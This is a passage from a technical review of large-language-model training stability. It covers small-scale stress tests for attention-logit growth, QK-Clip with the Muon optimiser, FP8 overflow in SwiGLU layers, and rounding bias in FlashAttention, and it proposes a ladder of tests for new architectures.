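As in the xLSTM comparison, the shared recipe may have favoured some designs. Zhao and colleagues reply that tuning each design separately would bring back the bias they wanted to remove, and that Softpick and normalised queries and keys improved without separate tuning. They accept that a different recipe might stabilise the designs that diverged, and that some designs that failed might become useful at larger sizes. They limit their conclusions to models of 1.2 to 3 billion parameters, their benchmarks and their recipe.

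Narang and colleagues argued that a useful modification should not need much tuning. They tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, a looped model, and lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still well above the baseline's 2.182. This is some evidence that tuning cannot bring every design level with its baseline, but 25 attempts are few compared with the 256 that Lourie and colleagues needed at each size for an accurate scaling law.

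Training both designs with the same recipe shows whether the new one works as a drop-in replacement. But a developer building a new model can change the recipe too, so comparing the best version of each design is more useful. The comparison is fair if each design gets the same number of tuning runs, chosen in advance. Before recording a failure, the developer should also check the new design's code against the published equations and try to reproduce one published result.

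### A ladder of tests

Suppose the developer wants to train a mixture of experts with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens. This takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations by the 6ND rule. A run in the Tencent study took about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations at the smaller size and 4.1 × 10²⁰ at the larger, so the full run needs more than 10,000 times the compute of the smaller run and more than 4,000 times that of the larger.

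The two tests also don't cover the effect of long training. The 1.2-billion-parameter models were trained on about 19 tokens per parameter and the 3-billion-parameter models on about 8, while the full run would use 333. The ladder below therefore adds a long run of a small model and a trial of the full run at an intermediate size.

| Test | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Question to decide | Reason to stop |
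|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 1.2 billion | 23 billion | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | Does the design differ from the baseline by more than the noise? | Clearly worse after equal tuning |
| Larger size | 3 billion | 23 billion | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | Does it train on every seed and keep its lead? | Repeated divergence, or a lead that turns into a deficit |
| Longer training | 1.2 billion | 400 billion | 2.9 × 10²¹ | Does the lead last at 333 tokens per parameter? | A lead that shrinks towards zero |
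| Rehearsal | 7 billion | 300 billion | 1.3 × 10²² | Do the loss and internal values match predictions from the smaller runs? | An unexplained spike, or a loss outside the predicted range |
| Full run | 30 billion | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | | |

At the screening stage, the developer should keep a design whose result is within the noise if it has another advantage, such as handling long inputs more efficiently. If several designs are promising, the developer should test all of them at the larger size, if the budget allows, rather than choose by rank, because the order changed at 3 billion parameters.

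If a run diverges, the developer should pause the ladder. They can lower the learning rate for both designs, check the code and repeat the run. If the new design then trains but loses its lead, or needs a setting that makes it slower than the baseline, it has failed the test. If it trains and keeps its lead, the developer should restart from the screening stage with the new settings, because the earlier results came from a different recipe.

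The smallest models take so little compute that each design can be run with more seeds. Ten runs of each of two designs at 1.2 billion parameters would take 0.2% of the full run's compute. With the noise that Zhao and colleagues measured, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.0009, small enough to detect a gain of 0.003. A rehearsal with one run per design would take 1.4%, and the full run would still use more than 140 times as much compute as either rehearsal run.

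## Provoking large-scale instabilities in small models

Three of the designs in the Tencent study diverged only at 3 billion parameters. Developers would rather find such faults before paying for the larger runs, and one way to do so is to make a small model unstable on purpose. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, did this by raising the learning rate. They reproduced two failures that other researchers at Google had seen in much larger models, one in the attention layers and one in the network's final output.

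### Attention-logit growth

The attention logit q·k/√d, for a query q and a key k of dimension d, depends on two learned matrices, so doubling the size of both makes the logit four times as large. Most other values in the network grow only in proportion to a single matrix. Wortsman and colleagues suspect this is why attention logits are the first to become too large. In their runs, the norms of the queries and keys grew, but their directions did not become more similar.

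Suppose an attention head gives two tokens logits of 2 and 1, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If every entry in the query and key matrices triples, the logits become 18 and 9, and the first token gets 99.99% of the weight. The gradient that passes back through the softmax is proportional to the product of the two weights, so it becomes about 1,600 times smaller, and the head can hardly learn to attend to the other token.

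Dehghani and colleagues ran into this problem in 2023 with ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. Their remedy, query-key normalisation, replaces the logit with

Norm(q)·Norm(k)/√d.

Each normalised vector has a length of at most √d, so the dot product cannot exceed d and the logit cannot exceed √d, which is 11.3 for 128-dimensional keys. But the normalisation usually includes learned multipliers, and the limit rises if they grow.

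### Output-logit drift

The network's last layer gives every possible next token a score y_i, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(y_i)/Z, where Z is the sum of e^(y_j) over all tokens.

Taking logarithms gives log p_i = y_i − log Z. The scores equal the log-probabilities only when log Z is zero, and the training loss does not keep log Z at zero. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 give the same probabilities and loss as scores of −999, −1,000 and −1,001.

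The second set is more vulnerable to rounding error. Between −1,024 and −512, bf16 values are 4 apart, so a network that stored its scores in bf16 would round all three to −1,000 and give the tokens equal probability. When Wortsman and colleagues trained a model with 2.4 million parameters at a learning rate of 0.1, its scores became very negative towards the end of training and the run failed.

Google's developers had described this drift in 2022 in PaLM, a large language model whose training also suffered sudden loss spikes. They added a term called the z-loss to the training loss:

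0.0001 × (log Z)².

The z-loss adds 0.01 to the loss at log Z = −10 and 100 at log Z = −1,000, so training strongly pushes the scores back as they drift. Without weight decay, the scores drifted in small models of every size, and adding the z-loss fixed this. Weight decay also helped in the larger of these models.

### Learning-rate sensitivity

Wortsman and colleagues trained each model size at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3, using AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Every run lasted 100,000 steps, or about 13 billion tokens. Without query-key normalisation, larger models diverged at lower learning rates. With it, a model of 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully even at 0.3, a thousand times the rate in the Tencent study.

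They summarise such a sweep in one number, the learning-rate sensitivity:

average over the learning rates η of [min(L(η), L₀) − L*].

L(η) is the final validation loss at learning rate η, L₀ is the loss before training, and L* is the best loss in the sweep. Taking the minimum of L(η) and L₀ keeps a run that diverges to infinity from dominating the average. In an invented sweep with L₀ = 10.4, five runs end at losses of 3.3, 3.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.6, and two diverge. The excesses over the best loss are 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.5, 7.3 and 7.3, so the sensitivity, which is their mean, is 2.2. If a remedy brought the two diverged runs down to a loss of 3.7, the sensitivity would fall to 0.3.

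Sensitivity is useful only alongside the full curve of loss against learning rate, because a model that learns nothing at any rate has a sensitivity of zero. If the best learning rate changes, the range of rates used to measure sensitivity has to move with it. A change that alters what the learning rate means makes the comparison invalid.

Query-key normalisation made models less sensitive to the learning rate, but sensitivity still rose with model size, with or without it. Sensitivity rose faster with added depth than with added width, so a deep, narrow model is a good candidate for a stress test. A longer warm-up, the period in which the learning rate climbs to its peak, reduced sensitivity, most clearly in the larger models. Maximal update parametrisation kept the best learning rate steady as models widened, but it did not reduce sensitivity or remove the need for query-key normalisation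 at high learning rates.

The earlier argument about width suggests one reason why a high learning rate makes a small model behave like a large one. Under the standard parametrisation, raising the learning rate tenfold changes a hidden layer's output in one step as much as raising the width tenfold does. This cannot be the whole explanation, because sensitivity still rose with size under maximal update parametrisation.

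### Predicting a failure at the next size

Developers can't predict when a large model will break at a normal learning rate just by seeing a small one break at an extreme rate. Wortsman and colleagues therefore recorded the largest attention logit in the first block, where logits were usually highest, at step 2,000 of each run. Much earlier readings were uninformative, and much later the unstable runs had already diverged.

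Every run with a logit above 10,000 at that step later diverged. For each learning rate, they fitted a quadratic curve to the largest logit as a function of model size. At a rate of 0.01, the largest logit had stayed below 10,000 in every model so far, but the curve crossed that level at the next size. They then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model at this rate, without normalisation. It diverged, and its largest logit was close to the predicted value.

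The researchers also tested whether large logits cause the damage or only accompany it. In a model with 10 million parameters, they rescaled the queries and keys to hold the largest logit near a chosen value. The loss began to worsen at about 1,000. At 10,000 it was worse than that of a model with no attention or feed-forward layers, which predicts the next token from the current one alone. A developer can therefore find the dangerous level in a tiny network. The prediction has succeeded only once, one step beyond the measured sizes, which is little evidence that it would hold for a model a hundred times larger.

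Tracking internal values across model sizes also revealed an unexpected problem with an Adam setting that an ordinary small test would have given no reason to question. To compute an update, Adam divides by the typical gradient size plus a small constant, ε, usually 10⁻⁸. Gradients shrank as models and learning rates grew. When the gradient is about 10⁻⁸, ε roughly halves the update, and with smaller gradients the layer almost stops learning. At 4.8 billion parameters and a learning rate of 0.3, lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ made the run diverge.

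### A procedure for a new design

Zhang and colleagues' test of hyper-connections at ten times the reference learning rate, described earlier, was a strain test on a large model. A developer can do much of the same work on small ones:

1. Train the new design and the baseline at four or more sizes, with about seven learning rates at each. Centre the range on the best rate and extend it until some runs fail.
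2. Record the values in the table below at regular intervals, for each layer and head. Add any value that the analysis on paper marked as able to grow, such as the gain of a product of mixing matrices or the decay factor of a recurrent layer.
3. Plot final loss against learning rate for each size. Check whether the highest workable rate falls faster with size in the new design than in the baseline.
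4. For each failed run, find which value left its normal range first. Force that value to several levels in a small model to see where the loss starts to suffer.
5. At the learning rate planned for the full run, plot the value against size and predict it for the next size up. Train that size for a few thousand steps and compare.
6. Add a remedy, give it to both designs, and repeat the sweep.

| Value to record | Warning sign | Remedy |
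|---|---|---|
| Largest attention logit in each head | Above about 1,000, or heading there as size grows | Query-key normalisation |
| log Z at the output | Far from zero, especially late in training | z-loss or weight decay |
| Typical gradient size in each layer | Close to Adam's ε | Smaller ε |

The 28 runs for one design use models of 10, 40, 160 and 640 million parameters, each trained on 13 billion tokens. Together they take about 4.7 × 10²⁰ operations, slightly more than one run at 3 billion parameters in the Tencent study. Wortsman and colleagues found that halving the number of steps hardly changed the sensitivity they measured, so a developer can probably halve the compute.

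The sweep would also help determine whether the learning rate or the added depth made HybridNorm diverge in the Tencent study. If the learning rate was the cause, the 1.2-billion-parameter version should diverge at a lower learning rate than the baseline. If both diverge at the same learning rate, the added depth is the more likely cause.

A design that becomes unstable at a learning rate of 0.1 may still be stable at the rate planned for the full run, so a failure in this test is only a warning. The procedure therefore compares the design with a baseline at the same high learning rate and tracks how the results change with model size.

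### How a new optimiser reopened the problem

By 2023 developers had a remedy for attention-logit growth that worked with AdamW, but the problem returned when some of them switched to Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024. Muon keeps a running sum of the gradients for each weight matrix. A matrix can stretch its input by different amounts in different directions, and Muon replaces the sum with the nearest matrix that stretches its input equally in every direction. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that this helps the network learn rare facts, whose gradients would otherwise be small compared with those of common facts.

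Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, adopted Muon because it reached a lower loss with the same data and compute. According to the company's announcement of K2, attention logits exploded while the developers were scaling up an earlier model, Moonlight, and this happened more often with Muon than with AdamW. The technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes training a mixture-of-experts model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, in which the largest attention logit passed 1,000 within 15,000 steps. The developers associate logits this large with loss spikes and occasional divergence.

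The developers hypothesize that the difference arises because Muon's updates act equally in all directions, while Adam's act strongly in only a few. A Muon update would therefore be more likely to line up with a direction in which the weights are already large and enlarge them further. This growth would compound in the logit, which depends on both the query and key matrices. The developers confirmed that Muon spreads weights over more directions, but not that this causes the explosion.

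A small model trained with Muon may not show logit instability. Wang and colleagues saw stable logits in a model with 160 million parameters, but its attention layers already contained normalisation, so we can't tell from this result whether its small size prevented instability.

### QK-Clip

K2 could not use query-key normalisation because its attention design, multi-head latent attention, saves memory by storing one compressed vector per token instead of full keys and values. The model never computes the full keys when it generates text, so it cannot normalise them. Capping the attention logits was no better, because the queries and keys can still keep growing.

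The developers instead shrink the weights with a method they call QK-Clip. After each optimiser step, they compare each head's largest logit on the batch, S, with a threshold τ. If S is greater than τ, they multiply both the head's query matrix and its key matrix by √(τ/S).

Suppose the largest logit is 400 and the threshold is 100. Then γ is 0.25 and its square root is 0.5, so the query and key weights are each halved. For the same inputs, the largest logit becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 400 = 100, and the other logits in the head also shrink to a quarter. If the second-largest logit was 380, its token previously got about two billionths of the top token's attention weight. Its logit is now 95 and it gets about 0.7% of the top token's weight, enough for some gradient to pass.

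In K2, part of each key encodes word position and is shared by all heads. Shrinking this part would also affect heads that don't need clipping, so the developers leave it unchanged and multiply the matching part of the query by the full γ.

*Kimi K2* reports that the full model, with about 1 trillion parameters, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. In the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the attention heads exceeded the threshold of 100 at least once. After that none did, and the clip had no further effect. In a pair of smaller models with 3 billion parameters each, clipping at a threshold of 30 made almost no difference to the loss, which suggests that clipping does little harm.

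Nobody trained K2 without the clip, so the smooth run does not prove that the clip prevented spikes. The mid-scale model is the evidence that the clip was needed. K2's logits rose quickly to 100, stayed there, and later fell by themselves, which is evidence that the clip worked.

### Where the remedies fail

*Controlling changes to attention logits* (Anson and Aitchison, 2025) applies the kind of strain test described above to QK-Clip. Anson and Aitchison trained models of about 1 billion parameters with Muon at learning rates of 0.0003, 0.003 and 0.03. At the lowest rate, all the remedies performed about equally well. At 0.003, QK-Clip did worse than the others, particularly with multi-head latent attention. At 0.03, it was unstable, while query-key normalisation remained stable. A developer who compared the remedies only at the lowest rate would have seen little reason to prefer one.

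They attribute instability to how far the logits move in one step, rather than how large they are. If ΔQ and ΔK are the changes to the queries and keys, the logits change by approximately

(Q·ΔK + ΔQ·K)/√d.

Large keys therefore amplify any change to the queries, and large queries amplify any change to the keys. The paper's own method divides the learning rate of each query matrix by the size of the matching key matrix, and that of each key matrix by the size of the query matrix. If the key weights triple, the learning rate of the query weights falls to a third. This method was stable at a learning rate of 0.03 and gave the lowest loss among the methods suited to latent attention. The runs lasted only 5,000 steps and used one family of models, so they show a weakness of QK-Clip under strain but do not contradict K2's success at its own settings.

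Motif Technologies reported a different weakness in August 2026. In Motif 3, 80 query heads share 16 key heads, five to each. When the developers split the clipping equally between queries and keys in preliminary experiments, the shared key weights shrank faster than training could restore them and eventually approached zero. The developers attribute this to gradients from the query heads partly cancelling when they reach the shared key.

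Their solution gives the key a smaller share of the reduction. With G query heads per key head, they set r = 1/(1 + √G) and multiply the key weights by γ^r and the query weights by γ^(1−r). For five heads, r is about 0.31. In the example with γ = 0.25, the key weights shrink to 0.65 of their size and the query weights to 0.38, and the logit still falls to a quarter. Assuming no recovery in between, ten clips with γ = 0.8 would leave the key at half its size, compared with a third under the equal split. K2 applied the equal split only to weights that belong to a single head, so this fault could not have shown up in its smooth run.

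Some models use a weaker variant of query-key normalisation that normalises the queries of all heads together instead of each head separately. Wortsman and colleagues found this only slightly worse with AdamW. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes models based on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and trained with Muon, in which logits kept growing in a few heads and the gradient then spiked. Normalising each head separately stopped the growth.

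Sharing one normalisation across attention heads hardly mattered with one optimiser but caused instability with another. Sharing can cause instability because it raises the limit on the logits. When 32 heads of dimension 128 share one normalisation, nearly all of the norm of the query and key vectors can be in a single head. With multipliers of 1, that head's logits can reach 32 × 11.3, or about 360, compared with 11.3 when each head has its own normalisation.

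The better remedy also depends on the model. In the vision network of the driving system *DriveZero* (2026), the largest logit was still 5,125 with query-key normalisation, but 995 with QK-Clip at a threshold of 1,000. Some training needs neither remedy. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the largest logit stayed within 1% of its starting value during a form of fine-tuning, and that clipping made the paper's own optimiser worse. A developer who changes the optimiser, how heads share keys, or the phase of training should therefore repeat the strain test with the remedy in place.

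### Whether large models are harder to tune

The finding that sensitivity rises with size seems to contradict Lourie and colleagues' finding that good settings become more common as models grow, though the studies differ in several respects.

| | Wortsman and colleagues | Lourie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 2.4 million to 4.8 billion parameters | 4 million to 268 million |
| Settings varied | Learning rate, usually 0.0003 to 0.3 | Seven settings at once, at random |
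| Training tokens | About 13 billion at every size | More for larger models |
| Parametrisation | Standard, and maximal update in some runs | Not maximal update |
| Measure | Average excess loss over the sweep | Share of runs close to the best loss |
| Effect of size | Excess loss rises | Share rises from 7.9% to 28.1% by 134 million |

The choice of measure alone could explain the conflict. For example, a small model's seven runs might exceed its best loss by 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, and a large model's by 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.6, 4 and 7. The small model has two runs within 0.28 of its best, which is equivalent to 0.1 bits per character at four characters per token, and the large model has four. Yet the average excess is 0.36 for the small model and 1.7 for the large one, because two of the large model's runs failed badly. The large model is easier to tune but fails more severely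 at high learning rates.

The range matters for the same reason. A sweep that reaches 0.3 includes the failures, which a sweep that stops earlier misses because it covers only the broad region of good settings. The difference in training data may also contribute, since Lourie and colleagues saw sensitivity drop most when model size and data grew together. But it is probably not the main cause, because Wortsman and colleagues varied the number of steps fourfold with little effect.

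Maximal update parametrisation did not remove the rise in sensitivity in the first study, but Lourie and colleagues note that it might change their result. Until someone applies both measures to the same models, the safest reading is that small errors in its settings harm a large model less than a small one, but that the large model fails at a lower learning rate.

### Failures that a high learning rate will not reveal

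Wortsman and colleagues studied runs that diverge slowly, and did not test whether sudden loss spikes in small models predict spikes in large ones. Spikes appear to have a different mechanism. The loss surface tends to become more sharply curved during training, until the optimiser's steps are too large for the curvature. The loss then jumps, the parameters move to a flatter region, and training continues. With Adam, spikes are more likely when the running average of squared gradients decays slowly, so a developer should vary this decay rate as well as the learning rate.

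Some failures occur only in large models. A shallow model has few mixing matrices through which a gain can compound, whatever its learning rate. A high learning rate also cannot expose a causal leak that only a large model can exploit, or a bug in code that only a large model runs. A stable learning-rate sweep does not test whether the finished model can recall a detail from a long document.

A few thousand fast steps also cannot replace a million slow ones when an error builds up a little at each step, or when the cause is low-precision arithmetic. The same remedies may still work in these cases. In *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026), clipping the queries and keys rescued low-precision runs in which attention was collapsing. But the developer first needs a test that runs long enough, and in the right number format, for the fault to appear.

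## Failures that need long training or low-precision arithmetic

A training run can go wrong after weeks of smooth progress, even if the design, data and settings haven't changed. One reason is that rounding errors accumulate. As with the sums over width described earlier, the total error grows with the square root of the number of steps if the errors have random signs, but in proportion to the number of steps if they all have the same sign. Errors with the same sign add up to 100 times as much as random ones after 10,000 steps and 1,000 times as much after a million, so a bias too small to notice in a short run can dominate the error in a long one.

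Training can also slowly change the weights so that they produce very large internal values. Whether these cause a failure depends on the number format. Values in the thousands are well within the range of bf16, but one common 8-bit format can't represent values above 448.

### SwiGLU and the limit of 448

Developers train in FP8 (8-bit floating point) because recent processors multiply FP8 numbers faster than 16-bit ones. For weights and activations they usually choose the E4M3 format, which has four bits for the exponent and three for the fraction.

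In SwiGLU, the gated feed-forward layer mentioned earlier, each unit has two learned weight vectors, w₁ and w₂, and for an input vector x it outputs

(w₁·x)(w₂·x)σ(w₂·x).

Suppose w₂·x is 22, so that σ(22) is almost exactly 1. If the two weight vectors point in unrelated directions, w₁·x is probably much smaller, say 1, and the output is 22. If the vectors are identical, w₁·x is also 22 and the output is 484, which exceeds the E4M3 limit. A value of 21 gives 441, which still fits. As w·x grows, the output for identical vectors approaches the square of w·x.

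In *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs*, Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in FP8. Its loss diverged after about 200 billion tokens (the paper's introduction says 220 billion), while the same model in bf16 stayed stable. The longest earlier FP8 study they cite stopped at 100 billion tokens.

In one unit that produced outliers, the two weight vectors were almost uncorrelated after 8 billion tokens. Between 125 and 210 billion tokens, their correlation rose steeply and both vectors grew longer. Keeping only the SwiGLU output in bf16 prevented the divergence, which is good evidence that FP8 failed at that output.

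Fishman and colleagues also offer a proof that the vectors must align, but its equations also allow vectors that are not parallel. Training with weight decay converges when the gradient of the data loss balances the decay term. For large inputs, where the slope of σ is close to zero, this balance requires w₁ = Aw₂ and w₂ = Aw₁, where A is a symmetric matrix that depends on the data. They conclude that w₁ equals w₂ or −w₂. However, if A has the eigenvalues 1 and −1, with eigenvectors u and v, then w₁ = u + v and w₂ = u − v satisfy both equations without being parallel. The measured correlations are therefore better evidence of alignment than the proof.

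### Rescaling and its weakness

Training code normally rescales values before converting them to FP8. Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, describe a common method, delayed scaling, which multiplies each matrix by

448 / (largest magnitude in the last 1,024 steps).

If the largest SwiGLU output in that period was 40, the factor is 11.2 and the format can hold original values up to 40. If a unit then outputs 441, the conversion overflows or cuts the value to 40. Once that single outlier enters the history, the factor falls to about 1.02. For the next 1,024 steps, magnitudes below about 0.001 round to zero, compared with about 0.0001 before.

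As a remedy, Fishman and colleagues propose Smooth-SwiGLU, which gives every unit its own scaling factor and reverses the scaling after the next matrix multiplication, so an outlier in one unit no longer affects the others. Their FP8 model matched the bf16 model on benchmarks and trained 34% faster. Leaving the SwiGLU output in bf16 instead gave a 27% speedup.

### Other causes of FP8 failures

Hernández-Cano and colleagues consider the SwiGLU explanation incomplete. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 420 billion tokens with xIELU, an activation function that grows quadratically without alignment, and it did not diverge. Their design normalises each layer's output instead of its input, and its activations had far weaker outliers than Llama's. So quadratic growth is not enough to cause a failure if the inputs stay small.

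Outliers can also form without a gated unit. In *TWEO*, Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025) found an activation of 880 in a vision transformer with ordinary feed-forward layers. They traced it to two consecutive weight matrices that had aligned along one direction, and a formula based on that direction alone predicted 884. A trained language model still produced outliers above 1,000 when they fed it random numbers, while an untrained model given real text did not, so the cause lies in what the weights have learned.

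A claim that a design is stable in FP8 needs to specify which operations use FP8. Two results for small models with GELU, an activation function without a gate, seem to conflict. Fishman and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-3 model in FP8 without trouble. When Liang and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, its perplexity was 170 in FP8 but 20 in bf16. However, they also used FP8 for the normalisation and the final layer, which developers usually keep in a more precise format.

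Model size also affects low-precision training. *μnit Scaling* (2025) reports that standard models with 13 billion parameters failed to converge properly in FP8, while models with fixed scaling factors based on layer width kept their quality. *Elucidating the Design Space of FP4 training* (2025) found that the gap between 4-bit and bf16 training grew with model size even with Smooth-SwiGLU.

### Switching to FP8 late in a run

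*Apertus* (2025) switched the linear layers of its open 8-billion-parameter model to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens. Throughput rose by 26%, and the loss immediately rose by about 0.01. Training then stayed stable for 300 billion tokens before the loss rose much further and the gradient norm became unstable. *Apertus* returned to an earlier checkpoint and finished training without FP8.

The stable phase gave no reason to stop. A loss increase of 0.01 is small enough to accept for a 26% gain in speed, and the phase lasted longer than the roughly 200 billion tokens after which Llama 2 diverged in FP8. *Apertus* does not trace the later rise to a particular component. The model used xIELU instead of SwiGLU, so its failure is further evidence that replacing SwiGLU does not by itself make FP8 safe. The later model of Hernández-Cano and colleagues also used xIELU but changed the normalisation,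 which may explain why it remained stable.

### Clamping, PowLU and changed normalisation

Clamping limits the values of the two factors of SwiGLU. *DeepSeek-V4* restricts the linear factor to between −10 and 10 and caps the gate at 10, so no output can exceed 100 in magnitude. The developers had seen repeated loss spikes, which they linked to outliers in the mixture-of-experts layers. Returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only until the next spike. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that clamping removed the outliers without reducing performance, but includes no comparison run without it. The developers also changed how the router was updated, so clamping's contribution is unclear.

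*PowLU* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hard limit with slower growth. For a positive gate value z, PowLU multiplies the linear factor by z^(3/(√z + 1))·σ(z). As z grows, the exponent falls towards zero, so with aligned weights the output grows almost linearly. The table compares the outputs when both factors have the same input.

| Input to both factors | SwiGLU | SwiGLU with DeepSeek's clamp | PowLU |
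|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 22 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 53 |
| 22 | 484 | 100 | 112 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 100 | 214 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 351 |

PowLU has no upper limit and exceeds 448 at an input of about 142. Clamping keeps the output below 448, but beyond the clamp's limits the output no longer changes with the input, so the gradient through the clamped factor is zero.

In models with 26 million to 368 million active parameters, PowLU's scaling curve almost coincided with SwiGLU's, so these small tests gave no reason to choose PowLU. The two differed in a large FP8 run, where SwiGLU's loss spiked mainly after step 76,200. Clamping delayed the spikes to about step 77,000, and PowLU had none in the period shown. The same SwiGLU model in bf16 was also stable, and its loss was lower.

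This is weaker evidence against clamping than it appears, because Jiang and colleagues inserted the clamp and PowLU into a run whose weights had already adapted to SwiGLU. DeepSeek used the clamp throughout training. A fair comparison would train each version from the start, past the point where SwiGLU fails.

Changing the normalisation prevents large values from building up. Hernández-Cano and colleagues removed the normalisation before each layer, normalised each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, and normalised queries and keys without learned multipliers. Their models could then use FP8 inside attention as well, whereas every existing design in their comparison, including Llama 3 with Smooth-SwiGLU, diverged within 20 billion tokens with FP8 there. Their 8-billion-parameter models trained 35–40% faster than the bf16 baseline, but the runs covered only 20 billion tokens.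 This remedy changes the architecture, so a developer who adopts it would have to repeat the earlier comparisons with the baseline.

Liang and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss instead of changing the architecture. The penalty is proportional to the average of (|a|/3)⁴ over the outputs a of every block. This term is about 0.06 for an output of 1.5 and 10,000 for an output of 30. With the penalty, their 7-billion-parameter GPT-2 model reached a perplexity of 12.0 in FP8, compared with 67 without it. The penalty also prevents the massive activations that networks normally use as constants, so developers should check that the model hasn't lost any abilities.

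### Biased rounding in FlashAttention

A low-precision run can also fail while every value stays well within range. FlashAttention is a widely used program that computes attention in blocks to save memory. For more than two years, users reported that small GPT-2 models trained with it in bf16 suddenly diverged after several thousand steps. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) traced the failure to how bf16 rounds certain sums.

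The program subtracts the largest of a token's attention scores from all of them before exponentiating, so the top score gets a weight of e⁰ = 1. It multiplies the value vectors by these unnormalised weights, adds up the results, rounds the sum to bf16, and later divides it by the sum of the weights. If two tokens tie for the top score, both get a weight of exactly 1, and their bf16 values enter the sum unchanged.

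Suppose these values are −2.359375 and −2.34375. Their sum is −4.703125. Numbers of this size are 0.03125 apart in bf16, and the sum is exactly halfway between −4.6875 and −4.71875. Such ties normally round up about as often as down. But if the other tokens add a small negative amount, the sum becomes −4.70399 and always rounds to −4.71875, an error of about −0.015. When the sum of the two large values is not a tie, bf16 can represent it exactly, and rounding only discards the small amount, an error of about +0.001. The errors are therefore biased negative whenever the values in that dimension are mostly negative.

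In the failing model, the effects of this bias on the weights accumulated from step to step instead of canceling out. FlashAttention reuses the rounded output to calculate the gradient, where the error multiplies a matrix formed from the keys and the layer's input. Qiu and Yao found that these matrices were very similar across tokens and training steps, so each step pushed the query weights slightly further in the same wrong direction. The weights eventually grew so large that the loss exploded.

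The researchers recorded the batches from a failed run and replayed them in every later experiment to rule out the data as the cause of any difference. Using FlashAttention in only the second layer reproduced the failure, and switching that layer to standard attention prevented it. Computing just the product of attention weights and values in 32 bits also prevented the failure.

Qiu and Yao's fix subtracts a different number from the attention scores when several tie for the maximum, so that no weight equals exactly 1. This doesn't change the result in exact arithmetic. With the fix, a 12-block GPT-2 model trained stably for 600,000 steps, and a larger one for 100,000. Qiu and Yao tested only GPT-2 models and caution that the finding may not extend to other architectures, larger models or FP8. They suggest that attention sinks make the fault more likely, because a sink often receives the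 top score.

### MiniMax-M1's precision mismatch

A precision fault can stay hidden throughout pretraining. MiniMax's 2025 technical report on M1, a mixture-of-experts model with mostly linear attention, describes one that appeared only in reinforcement learning. In this phase, one program generates the model's answers and another computes the updates. Both should assign the same probability to each token, because the update depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. In M1, they differed enough to keep the reward from rising.

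MiniMax traced the mismatch to large activations at the output layer. Rounding a token's score between 16 and 32 to bf16 can shift it by up to 0.0625, which changes the token's probability by up to about 6%. Computing the output layer in 32 bits raised the correlation between the two sets of probabilities from roughly 0.9 to 0.99, and the reward then increased. The fault had not appeared in smaller models with ordinary attention, and pretraining could not reveal it because pretraining doesn't involve comparing the two programs.

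### Tests for late and low-precision failures

A developer with a checkpoint from late in a run can continue it twice on the same batches, once in the planned format and once in a more precise one. A growing gap between the two runs suggests that the arithmetic is at fault. Because the test starts with weights that have already aligned, it can catch overflows that would take a new run months to reach. It can still end before the failure appears, as a replay of 100 billion tokens would have done for Apertus. A late checkpoint of the baseline can test a number format, but not a new component, because its weights were learned without that component.

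Training a small model with the new component for a long time can reveal slow alignment and accumulated bias, but it misses faults that need more depth or width. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 420 billion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.2% of the full run planned in the earlier example. The run should include the final lowering of the learning rate. One design that Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested trained for about 42 billion tokens at a constant rate, then diverged when the rate began to fall.

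It is unclear how to convert the length of a small run into that of a large one. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that when attention also used FP8, larger models diverged after more tokens, but those models also had lower learning rates and bigger batches. The table adds step counts calculated from their batch sizes.

| Design | Parameters | Tokens at divergence | Steps at divergence | Peak learning rate |
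|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 390 million | 0.7 billion | about 1,300 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3 | 1.5 billion | 1.1 billion | about 1,000 | 0.00025 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 6.6 billion | about 3,100 | 0.00015 |
| OLMo 2 | 390 million | 3.3 billion | about 6,300 | 0.001 |
| OLMo 2 | 1.5 billion | 15.9 billion | about 15,200 | 0.00025 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter Llama model failed after slightly fewer steps than the smaller one. Developers should therefore not assume that a larger model will train for longer before failing, and their test runs should match the planned run in steps as well as tokens where the budget allows.

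A reduced-precision stress run uses a coarser format than planned, or uses the planned format in more of the network. The Llama 3 models in the table failed within 7 billion tokens, far sooner than the Llama 2 model that used FP8 only in its linear layers. Monitoring internal values can shorten the test further. In one failing run, kurtosis, which measures how much a few extreme values dominate the rest, began to grow abnormally at 3 billion tokens, but the loss didn't diverge until about 15 billion. A stress run can also lead to rejecting a design that would have been safe in the planned format, so the baseline needs the same stress run.

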